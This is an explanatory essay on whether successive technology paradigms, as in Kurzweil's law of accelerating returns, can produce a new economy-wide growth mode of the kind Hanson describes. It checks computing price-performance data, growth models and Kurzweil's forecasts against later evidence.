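# Successive technology paradigms and economy-wide growth modes: why fast progress in one sector need not speed up the whole economy

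## What are technology paradigms and growth modes?

Technological paradigms and growth modes are two ways of dividing history into stages. A technological paradigm is a basic method of doing a job, such as computing with vacuum tubes, which engineers improve until it nears its limits and another method replaces it. A growth mode is a long period in which the whole economy grows at a roughly constant rate, very different from the rates before and after. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil based his theory of accelerating progress on technological paradigms, using computing as his main example. The economist Robin Hanson used growth modes to describe two million years of human history. Both ideas took shape around the end of the 1990s, and both men concluded that much faster change may lie ahead.

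Computing has advanced much faster than the economy as a whole. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, found that by most long-run measures the processing power a dollar buys has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s, doubling roughly every year and a half. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, calculated a similar rate for 2023 to 2025, when the performance bought by the average inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found slower rates, with doubling times of 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically use and 2.95 years for the top graphics chips of each date.

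World product, the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, grew by 3.5% in 2025. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). World product would double in 20 years at the first rate and in 23 years at the second. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates that it doubled about every 15 years on average over the twentieth century.

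Over sixty years, a quantity that doubles every eighteen months doubles forty times and grows by a factor of about a trillion, while one that doubles every twenty years doubles three times and grows by a factor of eight. Computers are part of the economy and most of the rest of the economy uses them, yet world product is growing no faster now than it did on average in the twentieth century, when computers were developed.

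### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. In symbols,

x(t) = x₀ · e^(gt)

where x₀ is the starting amount and g the growth rate. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(gT) equals 2, so T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 divided by g. Published statistics usually give a yearly percentage r, and the matching g is ln(1 + r). For slow growth the conversion hardly matters: 3.1% a year gives a doubling time of 22.7 years with it and 22.4 without. For fast growth it does. Epoch AI's 49% a year corresponds to a g of 0.40 and a doubling time of 1.7 years, and anyone who divided 0.693 by 0.49 would get 1.4. Small revisions to slow growth also move the doubling time more than one might expect. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had forecast 3.0% for 2026, and the later increase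 of a tenth of a point shortened the implied doubling time by about nine months.

Exponential growth can be slow. A population that doubles every 200,000 years is growing exponentially, though nobody could notice the growth within a lifetime. Growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant, and it appears as a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor.

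Most things that grow exponentially stop doing so. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling, and its standard formula is the logistic function:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which the quantity x reaches half of K, and r is the initial growth rate. At any point, x grows at the rate r(1 − x/K). When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its initial rate, and the curve is almost exactly an exponential. The rate falls to half its initial value at the halfway point and to a tenth at 90% of the ceiling. So someone with only early data cannot easily tell an S-curve from an exponential, and has little evidence of where K lies.

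Other curves bend the opposite way. In double exponential growth the percentage rate itself grows exponentially:

x(t) = A · e^(b·e^(ct))

The growth rate at time t is then b·c·e^(ct). If this rate starts at 10% a year and doubles every decade, the quantity's doubling time at the current rate is about 7 years at the start, 3.5 years after one decade and 1.7 years after two. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the quantity is finite at every date.

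Hyperbolic growth is more violent. Its simplest form is

x(t) = C / (t* − t)

where t* is a fixed future date. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), which equals x/C, so the rate rises in proportion to the size of the quantity. Each doubling uses up half of the time that remains. Eighty years before t* the next doubling takes forty years, the one after it twenty, then ten, and infinitely many doublings fit into the eighty years. Mathematicians call the date t* a finite-time singularity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population and put the date in the title of their article: Friday, 13 November 2026. The day has come and gone. Hanson was already describing such fits in the 1990s as notorious cases of believing a formula too literally, since population growth had slowed well before the curve could run away.

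The word "singularity" has a looser meaning in writing about technology than in mathematics. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used it for change so fast that it ruptures human history, but he said explicitly that growth rates stay finite. His curve is a double exponential, so there is no finite time t* at which it becomes infinite.

### World product, sectors and output shares

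World product is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians avoid counting the same thing twice by summing value added. Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) reproduces the World Bank's definition of value added as the value of what a producer makes, less the value of the goods and services used up in making it. If a phone maker buys chips for 100 dollars and other parts for 150, and sells the phone for 400, its value added is 150 dollars. The chips enter the total once, through the chip maker.

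Comparisons across time must also adjust for changing prices. The series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) runs from the year 1 to 2025 in international dollars, a hypothetical currency that buys the same quantity and quality of goods in every country and every year. Nobody has output statistics for earlier dates. Hanson's figures for the distant past come mainly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred output from population, reasoning that people lived near subsistence for most of history and consumption per head barely changed.

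Modern figures have weaknesses too. In many service industries, the World Bank notes, statisticians estimate output from inputs such as the number of employees, so the figures miss gains from better working methods. Growth is also understated when statisticians fail to measure improvements in quality, which is likely with fast-improving products such as computers. But these errors can't account for much of the gap in growth between computing and the whole economy. If world product doubled every year and a half, it would grow by nearly 60% a year, and it is hard to imagine an accounting error large enough to make that look like 3%.

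A sector is a group of producers that make similar things, such as food, buildings or computer chips. Its output share is the fraction of total spending or income that goes to it. A sector's direct contribution to total growth is roughly its output share multiplied by its own growth rate. A sector with 2% of output that grows by 50% in a year adds one percentage point to total growth, the same as a sector with half of all output that grows by 2%.

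Price-performance, the amount of a technical service that a fixed sum of money buys, is a different kind of quantity from either of these. It is a ratio that can double while the sector's income stays the same. If a dollar buys twice as much computing this year as last and customers spend the same number of dollars, they get twice the computing, but the computer industry's share of total spending does not change. Customers may also spend more or less, and price-performance alone does not determine which.

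### Kurzweil's paradigms and Hanson's modes

Kurzweil set out his account in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and then in the 2001 essay. He built on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* had gathered data on the power and cost of computing machines over the century; several later datasets also rest on Moravec's figures. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by the speed that a thousand inflation-adjusted dollars bought. He sorted them into five paradigms: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. As he told the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then the transistor, a different kind of device, took over. On his reading of the data, growth continued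 through these handovers and also sped up. The time it took for speed per thousand dollars to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950, to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. Kurzweil's explanation, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that each stage of technology supplies the tools for building the next.

Kurzweil deliberately chose to measure calculations per second per dollar, which applies equally to a relay machine and a laptop. Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to machines that have chips. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) defends the longer chart, which appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by arguing that customers pay for speed and storage and have no interest in transistor counts. Kurzweil's thesis also covers DNA sequencing,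 communications and even biological evolution since the first cells, but the five paradigms and their doubling times describe only one technical service, computing, over about a hundred years.

Hanson started with the economy as a whole. In a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the long history of economic growth looks like a sequence of exponential modes, and that a faster one might arrive within about fifty years. The full paper followed that September, with revisions up to 2000. Earlier researchers, including von Foerster, had fitted curves to population. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in its own study of the subject that Hanson was the first to model economic output over so long a span. He found that three modes, hunting, farming and industry, fit the record well. In his preferred version, world product doubled about every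 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode is still taking over in his model, and its doubling time is falling from about 15 years to about six. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson calculated that even a 15-year doubling time made growth about sixty times faster than under farming.

| | Technological paradigms | Growth modes |
|---|---|---|
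| Main proponent | Ray Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | Robin Hanson, 1998 to 2000 |
| Quantity | Calculations per second for 1,000 dollars | World product |
| Domain | Computing, with claims about technology and evolution at large | All goods and services |
| Span of the data | About 1890 to 2000 | About two million years |
| Evidence | 49 machines | 54 estimates, the older ones inferred from population |
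| Stages | Five | Three |
| Shape of each stage | S-curve | Exponential |
| Doubling time | Three years, falling to one | About 224,000 years, then 909, then 15 |

Both accounts describe a series of stages in which the later stages go faster, but they differ in scope and in the size of the speedup. A new computing paradigm takes over one job from an older method, and the doubling time of computing changed by a factor of three across the whole series. A new growth mode changes the pace of everything people produce, and in Hanson's data the doubling time fell by a factor of more than two hundred in the single step from hunting to farming. It is also uncertain whether the modes are real. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration could explain the speed of modern growth as easily as a new mode could, and there are few data points from the distant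 past to decide between them.

According to Hanson, processes that grow much faster than the economy are common, but they almost always slow down as the size of the total economy comes to limit them. Very rarely, he wrote, one of them reorganises the economy so deeply that overall growth speeds up to match it. He cited Moravec and Kurzweil, who had found that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades. He thought this suggestive because hardware was part of the economy and already grew about as fast as a new mode might. Hardware's growth rate alone cannot show whether it is one of the common cases or one of the rare ones. What else would have to be true for successive paradigms in one sector to start a new growth mode in the whole economy?

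## How does a chain of S-curves produce accelerating returns?

A single S-curve ends in a plateau. A chain of them can keep growth going if each new curve is already climbing when the last one flattens. That alone gives steady growth, but Kurzweil claimed that growth in computing speeds up. In his 2001 essay, he attributes the acceleration to two feedback loops and the continued growth to a supply of new paradigms.

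In the first loop, each stage of technology supplies tools to the next. Kurzweil's favourite example is computer design. In a talk published on the website Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By the time of the talk, a designer set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

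In the second loop, as computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it and put more resources into improving it. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil notes that manufacturers were doubling the power of each chip at the same cost and also making exponentially more chips. He argues that this loop raises the growth rate itself.

Neither loop can push a paradigm past its physical limits. As the paradigm's S-curve levels off, alternatives become more attractive and research money moves to them. Usually the successor already works in some niche. When vacuum tubes reached their limit around 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

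Kurzweil places this chain inside larger ones. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one S-curve. Computing as a whole has run through five such curves, and he expects it to keep growing exponentially throughout this century. Computing is one case of technological progress, which he treats as a continuation of biological evolution, in which DNA first recorded the results of successful experiments and a toolmaking species came much later. Because the history of computing contains only four handovers from one curve to the next, which is not much evidence for a law, he also relies on the longer record of evolution as a reason to expect a fifth.

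One objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits eat all the food in a new habitat. Kurzweil replied that evolutionary processes draw on two resources that are not close to running out. One is the growing stock of designs and tools that each stage passes on, and the other is the variety of the surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy limit computing, but thought that limit was a couple of centuries away.

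### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose that every paradigm multiplies price-performance by a factor M, and that a new paradigm takes over every τ years. The average growth rate g and the doubling time T are then

g = ln M / τ

T = τ · ln 2 / ln M

A thousandfold gain every 15 years gives a continuous growth rate of 0.46 per year and a doubling time of about 1.5 years. If the interval shrinks to 7.5 years, the doubling time falls to nine months. A millionfold gain every 15 years would give the same nine-month doubling time.

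The formula does not include the number of paradigms. Five paradigms of this kind take 75 years and ten take 150, and price-performance doubles every year and a half in both cases. Replacing paradigms at a steady pace therefore sustains the growth rate but does not raise it. We cannot infer how fast computing improves, or whether its improvement is accelerating, from the fact that integrated circuits are its fifth paradigm.

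Each S-curve must, at its steepest, grow faster than the long-run average to make up for slower growth when it flattens. On a logarithmic chart, the total therefore ripples around a straight line, steep in the middle of each paradigm and shallow where one paradigm replaces another. Kurzweil pointed out such ripples in some of his charts.

Growth accelerates only if the gain per paradigm rises or the interval between paradigms shrinks. If each paradigm lasts half as long as its predecessor, the chain ends in a finite-time singularity, as hyperbolic growth does. Kurzweil made the milder claim that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. The number of shifts per year then doubles each decade but stays finite at every date, and a constant gain per paradigm produces double-exponential growth.

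### The equations and the fitted curve

Kurzweil also wrote a small mathematical model of the two loops. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and N is spending on computation. He assumed that

V = C₁ · W

dW/dt = C₂ · N · V

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. In the second, the knowledge that the world gains each year is proportional to all the computing power in use, which is spending multiplied by the power each dollar buys. Putting the first into the second gives

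dW/dt = C₁C₂N · W

If spending is constant, W grows at the constant rate C₁C₂N, and V grows with it. That is ordinary exponential growth, and it takes only the first loop to produce it. Now let spending grow exponentially, N = N₀ · e^(nt). The growth rate of W becomes C₁C₂N₀ · e^(nt), which is itself an exponential, and the solution is

V(t) = V₀ · exp[(C₁C₂N₀ / n) · (e^(nt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, and the growth of spending is what makes it one.

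The 2001 essay has a different formula at this point:

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the right-hand side of Kurzweil's formula equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). With t² in the exponent, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. Kurzweil called the formula a double exponential, but in a double exponential the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year. His starting equations were sound, but he solved them incorrectly. He gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

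The slip did not affect his forecasts, because he took those from a curve fitted to his data on calculating machines, and that curve is a true double exponential. With S for calculations per second per thousand dollars, it is

log₁₀ S = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The slope of the curve gives the doubling time at any date.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, on the curve | Doubling time |
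|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 11 million billion | 0.9 years |

These figures are close to the doubling times Kurzweil reported in words. The curve's average doubling time is 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950, where he gave three, and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, where he gave two.

The acceleration is slow, with the growth rate doubling every 57 years and rising by a factor of 3.4 in a century. Kurzweil himself remarked that the growth rate was rising slowly, though exponentially.

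That slow rise is hard to reconcile with the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computation should also have risen by a factor of 3.4 over the twentieth century, or 1.2% a year. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Counting back at 1.2% gives nearly 280 billion dollars, in constant dollars, for 1900, when the leading machines were the tabulators of the US census. Actual spending must have been a tiny fraction of that in 1900 and grown much faster afterwards. The model reproduces the shape of the curve, but with spending growing that fast, its mechanism would have produced a much sharper acceleration. Either each doubling of spending raised the growth rate far less than the model requires, or something else held the growth rate down.

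The acceleration also doesn't come from paradigms following each other more quickly. On Kurzweil's dating, the first four paradigms lasted from 1890 to about 1958, an average of 17 years each, when the fifth, the integrated circuit, appeared. He expected three-dimensional circuits to become the sixth once transistors stopped shrinking, which he thought would happen by 2019. But according to the 2025 essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, the best value on his list for 2023 was Google's TPU v5e, which is still an integrated circuit, so the fifth paradigm has now lasted about as long as the first four combined.

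In terms of the chain formula, the gain per paradigm rose while the interval between paradigms grew longer. On Kurzweil's curve, the improvement from 1900 to 1958 is a factor of about 1.6 million, spread over four paradigms. From 1958 to 2000 it is a factor of about 160 million, all from the integrated circuit. Most of the acceleration in his data therefore happened within a single paradigm, and his account of handovers between paradigms does not explain it.

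### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most quoted prediction is that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil derived this figure from the claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

The sum works if the rate jumps at the start of each decade. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000 and brings 20 years of progress, the second brings 40, and the tenth brings 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same bookkeeping produces his statement that a century of progress will take only 25 years: 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century's total is

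(10 / ln 2) · (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

and the first 25 years bring 67 years of progress. Either way the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much as the twentieth, which matches Kurzweil's "almost a thousand times".

Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century depends much more on his assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade than on whether the rate rises in steps or smoothly. On his computing curve, the growth rate takes 57 years to double. If a year of progress means as many doublings of price-performance as computing achieved in 2000, integrating that growth rate over the century gives 196 years of progress, about a hundredth of his estimate.

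Kurzweil drew the ten-year doubling from other evidence, namely charts of historical milestones and the time major innovations took to arrive and spread. A thousand years ago, he wrote, a paradigm shift took a century or two, while the World Wide Web spread in a few years. These are adoption times, and a technology can spread faster without improving faster. He also never defined a unit for measuring a year of progress. Counting the yearly gain in calculations per second per thousand dollars would give a total far above 20,000, while counting doublings would give 196.

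### The assumptions behind the model

Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and he defended this as conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. A better circuit, a better processor layout and a better algorithm each improve a machine by some factor, and the factors compound. The result depends heavily on how strongly the improvements are assumed to compound. Two years before Kurzweil's essay, Moravec (1999) worked through several versions with the same W and V in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

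Moravec first assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people working without computers add to knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = e^t. Computing power then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, without any feedback from computers. An exponential chart therefore can't show that better computers caused the improvement in computers. They could hardly have caused the early improvement in Kurzweil's record, since he says the first designers used pencil and paper.

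When computers do all the research, dW/dt equals V, and Moravec's equations give V = −1/t, where t rises from negative values to zero. This is a hyperbola with a singularity at t = 0. The equations still produce a singularity if people also keep contributing at a steady rate.

Moravec thought that full compounding was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He tried progressively weaker versions, and each still produced a singularity until he reached V = W, which gave exponential growth. When he supposed that knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, so that V = W², the singularity returned. Kurzweil's V = C₁ · W has the same form as V = W, so it gives only exponential growth, but a modest amount of the compounding that Kurzweil cited in its defence would make it reach infinity in finite time.

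Kurzweil's 2005 appendix shows that if knowledge (W) increases at a rate proportional to any power of itself greater than one, it becomes infinite at a finite date. He set that result aside, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and that the data fit a double exponential. He then proposed a smaller correction, proportional to W · ln W, to represent the benefits of networks, and this again gives a double exponential. His reasons for preferring the double exponential are sensible, but he chose the model's form partly to match the data, so its fit is weak evidence that the feedback works as he described.

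The opposite risk is diminishing returns. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a general equation for the growth of knowledge X:

dX/dt = g · X^φ

The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, and if it is exactly 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls as discoveries become harder relative to what people already know. Kurzweil's model with constant spending has a φ of exactly 1, and he gives no reason why it shouldn't be slightly higher or lower.

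A value below 1 would do particular damage to his second loop. Suppose that

dW/dt = c · N · W^φ

with φ below 1 and spending N growing at the rate n. The growth rate of W is then c · N / W^(1−φ). It stops changing when the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which happens when W grows at the rate n / (1 − φ). With φ at one half and spending growing at 10% a year, knowledge ends up growing at a steady 20%. The extra money that was meant to produce acceleration is all spent on keeping the growth rate constant. If φ is very close to 1, growth can speed up for a long time before it settles, so a few decades of acceleration would not rule this case out. Diminishing returns would also explain why, on Kurzweil's curve, a huge rise in spending went with a growth rate only 3.4 times higher.

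Kurzweil's equations also leave out the S-curves. They model knowledge as growing smoothly forever, with no limits on individual technologies and no switch from one to the next, so he has to assume that each successor will arrive. He is right that an approaching limit draws investment into alternatives, but investment doesn't guarantee that a better method exists or that anyone will find it in time.

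Transport is the usual counterexample. It went through a series of paradigms from sail to jet engines, but *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the top speed of travel has barely changed in the 70 years since jet airliners appeared. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* added that the fastest military and passenger aircraft, the Blackbird and the Concorde, have both gone out of service without faster replacements. A defender could reasonably answer that airlines had little reason to pay for more speed, but would then be conceding that resources may stop flowing to a technology long before it reaches its physical limits. The defender could also reasonably answer that transport is not an information technology, but that means giving up the essay's claim that the law covers all technology.

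### The law in 2024

Kurzweil kept the argument almost unchanged for two decades. In *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, Kurzweil (2020) still claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will bring 200 centuries of progress. He made the main changes in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

Its introduction keeps the first loop, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. It also still predicts that new technologies will take over when transistors reach their limits, and that the Singularity, by which Kurzweil means a merger of human and machine intelligence, will come in about 2045. But it states the law for information technologies, whereas the essay applied it to every evolutionary process. Kurzweil also describes his chart of price-performance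 from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that the exponential growth rate stayed roughly constant rather than accelerating.

Kurzweil's newer figures also fall short of the old fitted curve. He calculated that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, up from the one year he gave in 2001. The old curve predicts a gain of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023, roughly twenty times the gain he found.

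The level of price-performance has also fallen behind the curve, which predicts about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a thousand dollars in 2023, close to the capacity that Kurzweil attributes to a human brain. *Halfway to the Singularity* uses Kurzweil's own data and puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. The best current chip listed in a LessWrong post, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for a thousand dollars with 8-bit numbers. The comparison is fair despite the low precision, because Kurzweil's forecast from 2000 onwards assumed the simpler kind of calculation that neural networks need.

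The curve reaches the H100's level in 2017, so a shortfall of about eighty times is a delay of six years. This helps explain how Kurzweil could miss by so much and still write that the world was on schedule. But the delay will grow if price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months, because the curve requires ever shorter doubling times. By 2045 the curve reaches about 10²⁴ calculations per second for a thousand dollars, while growth from the H100's level at the steady rate reaches about 10¹⁹.

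## Does the history of computing show steady acceleration?

Kurzweil's curve, fitted to 49 machines, shows computing improving a little faster every year since 1900. But *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), which covers 253 devices, finds that progress was slow until the Second World War, jumped around 1944, and then stayed fast without steadily accelerating.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. No single test works for both manual arithmetic and modern computers, so he linked several together. He compared pre-war machines by how fast they added, since nearly all commercial machines did only addition. For computers built between the war and about 1975, he used a formula that also counts memory, word length and the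 time taken by input and output. For later ones, he used benchmark suites, which time a computer on tasks such as compressing files or playing chess. To calculate cost, he spread each machine's price over its working life and added estimates of running costs.

Errors in such a chain could build up over a trillionfold improvement, so Nordhaus checked the index directly. Ray Fair ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications for him on a Dell personal computer. By that test the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, very close to the 410 billion given by the chained index.

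Nordhaus sorted the devices into seven stages: manual arithmetic (up to about 1900), mechanical machines (about 1623 to 1945), electromechanical machines (1902 to 1950), relays (1939 to 1944), vacuum tubes (1942 to 1961), transistors (1956 to 1979) and microprocessors (from 1971). The stages overlap, and four of them include part of the 1940s.

From 1850 to 2006 the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of seven trillion, or 19% a year on average. Hardly any of that fall came before the 1940s. Nordhaus put gains in that earlier period at around 3% a year, which he thought was probably close to the pace of the whole economy. His regression, which lets the trend in cost change every ten years from 1945, gives a lower pre-war figure that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table compares its results with the rates that Kurzweil's curve implies. All rates are continuous.

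| Period | Fall in cost per year, Nordhaus's data | Doubling time | Improvement per year, Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century | 23% (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 31% |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 40% |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 45% |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 51% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 58% |

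Kurzweil's curve matches the post-war average well. It implies growth of 44% a year from 1945 to 2006, and Nordhaus's figures give 47%. But on the curve growth speeds up every decade, whereas in Nordhaus's data it slowed for three decades in a row. Anyone with these figures in 1985 would have concluded that progress in computing was slowing. Only two of the changes in trend, the speedups of 1945 and 1985, are clearly larger than chance would produce.

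The first of these breaks fits Kurzweil's account well. Relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs all arrived within a few years, and machines that could run a program replaced machines that helped a clerk add. The best-fitting year for the break is 1944, though it doesn't fit clearly better than the years on either side.

Computing sped up sharply in the mid-1980s without a new paradigm. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from one underlying technology, a 1946 design for stored-program computers, run on descendants of a 1971 Intel chip.

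Nordhaus could not settle when the slow spell occurred or what caused it. His regression places it between 1975 and 1985, while his text speaks of the 1970s. On Kurzweil's dating, either period falls well inside the integrated-circuit era, when growth should have been steep. A defender could use Nordhaus's dates instead and argue that microprocessors were then replacing older transistor machines, and that a chain of S-curves flattens whenever one technology replaces another. But transistors replaced vacuum tubes in the late 1950s without any such dip.

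### The choice of machines and measures

The two records differ most before 1945. Kurzweil's curve rises about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945, while Nordhaus estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold between a skilled clerk and the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. Part of the gap arises because a smooth curve drawn through a record with a sudden jump has to start climbing before the jump.

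The early evidence is also thin. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of the early machines' speed differ by up to a factor of three. Speed also depended heavily on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

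Modern machines have the opposite problem, because there are too many ways to measure them. Nordhaus compared the scores of 30 personal computers, tested between December 1998 and November 1999, on two benchmarks. Performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the difference. Nordhaus changed measures around 1975, so the change may account for some of the slow improvement he found over the following decade.

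Official statistics give lower rates still. The US government's price index for personal computers fell by 29% a year between 1990 and 2004, after adjusting for inflation, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing fell by 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. One reason is that the price index covers the whole computer, and the disks, ports and casing were probably not getting cheaper as quickly as the chip. In late 2005 a Pentium chip cost 218 dollars and the Dell that contained it cost 809. These gaps between measures are as large as many of the differences between decades, so a modest speedup or slowdown in any one series is weak evidence of a change in the pace of progress.

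### Trends faster than exponential

Better support for Kurzweil comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They studied six measures: storage density, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-breaking machines and fitted the curve

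y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants that the data determine. As λ approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic and ends in a finite-time singularity. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin.

Information technology has not improved at one constant rate since the nineteenth century, but it is unclear how the rate rose. Nagy and colleagues also tried a double exponential, as Kurzweil had proposed, and a pair of exponentials joined at a break, as Nordhaus's account of the 1940s suggests. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair with a break scored best on five of the six measures and the double exponential came third overall, but the differences were too small to choose between them. A single jump in the 1940s would make a constant rate fail their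 test, even if the rate had not risen since.

Nagy and colleagues did not interpret the breaks as technological revolutions. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that anyone who picks the segments can tell any story. The warning applies equally to Nordhaus's ten-year periods. Another weakness of their approach is that they list only record-holders, so a stagnant decade, in which few machines set records, contributes few data points.

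Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, recounts a dispute between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who had criticised claims of exponential trends in computing. Kurzweil answered that in 1967 he had used a computer that cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions a second, and that he had recently bought one 4,000 times as fast for 2,000 dollars. Tuomi had not denied that computers had improved enormously. Comparing two machines gives an average rate of improvement, but it cannot show whether the growth was exponential, because many different curves fit two points.

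Rieber also extended the dataset that Nagy and colleagues had used. Computations per dollar kept growing exponentially, but other measures did worse. Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. The capacity of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Hard drive prices rose after floods damaged factories in Thailand in October 2011, then stayed fairly flat. If doubling times had kept getting shorter, all three of these measures would have improved faster and faster.

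### Prices after 2006

Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched processor prices to scores on four industry benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks time a single task, and the other two count how many tasks a machine finishes in a given time, which favours chips with many cores. Coyle and Hampton used base-10 logarithms, so the table shows their rates multiplied by 2.3 to make them comparable with Nordhaus's.

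| Period | Fall in cost per year, general-purpose processors | Fall in cost per year, graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 45% | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 21% | 33% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 19% |

At 3% a year, the computing that a dollar buys takes more than twenty years to double. That average includes one odd result, in which the cost of single tasks involving decimal arithmetic rose by 14% a year. But even the best of the four benchmarks improved by only 12% a year, compared with 72% on Kurzweil's curve for the same years.

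The slowdown began when chips reached a physical limit in about 2004. Until then, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip without overheating it. Clock speeds then stalled, and manufacturers added cores instead. Extra cores speed up work that a program can divide among them, but they help much less with a single long calculation.

Graphics chips, which do thousands of simple operations at once, kept improving faster, and by the 2010s AI researchers were using them heavily. How fast computing as a whole improved therefore depends on how much of it moved to these chips, and nobody has good figures for that. Coyle and Hampton estimated that costs fell by 4% a year from 2015 if graphics chips made up 5% of computing by 2022, by 19% if they made up half, and by 14% if the mix matched that of the world's top supercomputers. These estimates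 use chip prices, whereas Nordhaus priced whole computers, so the comparison is rough, but even the highest figure is below any post-war rate in his table.

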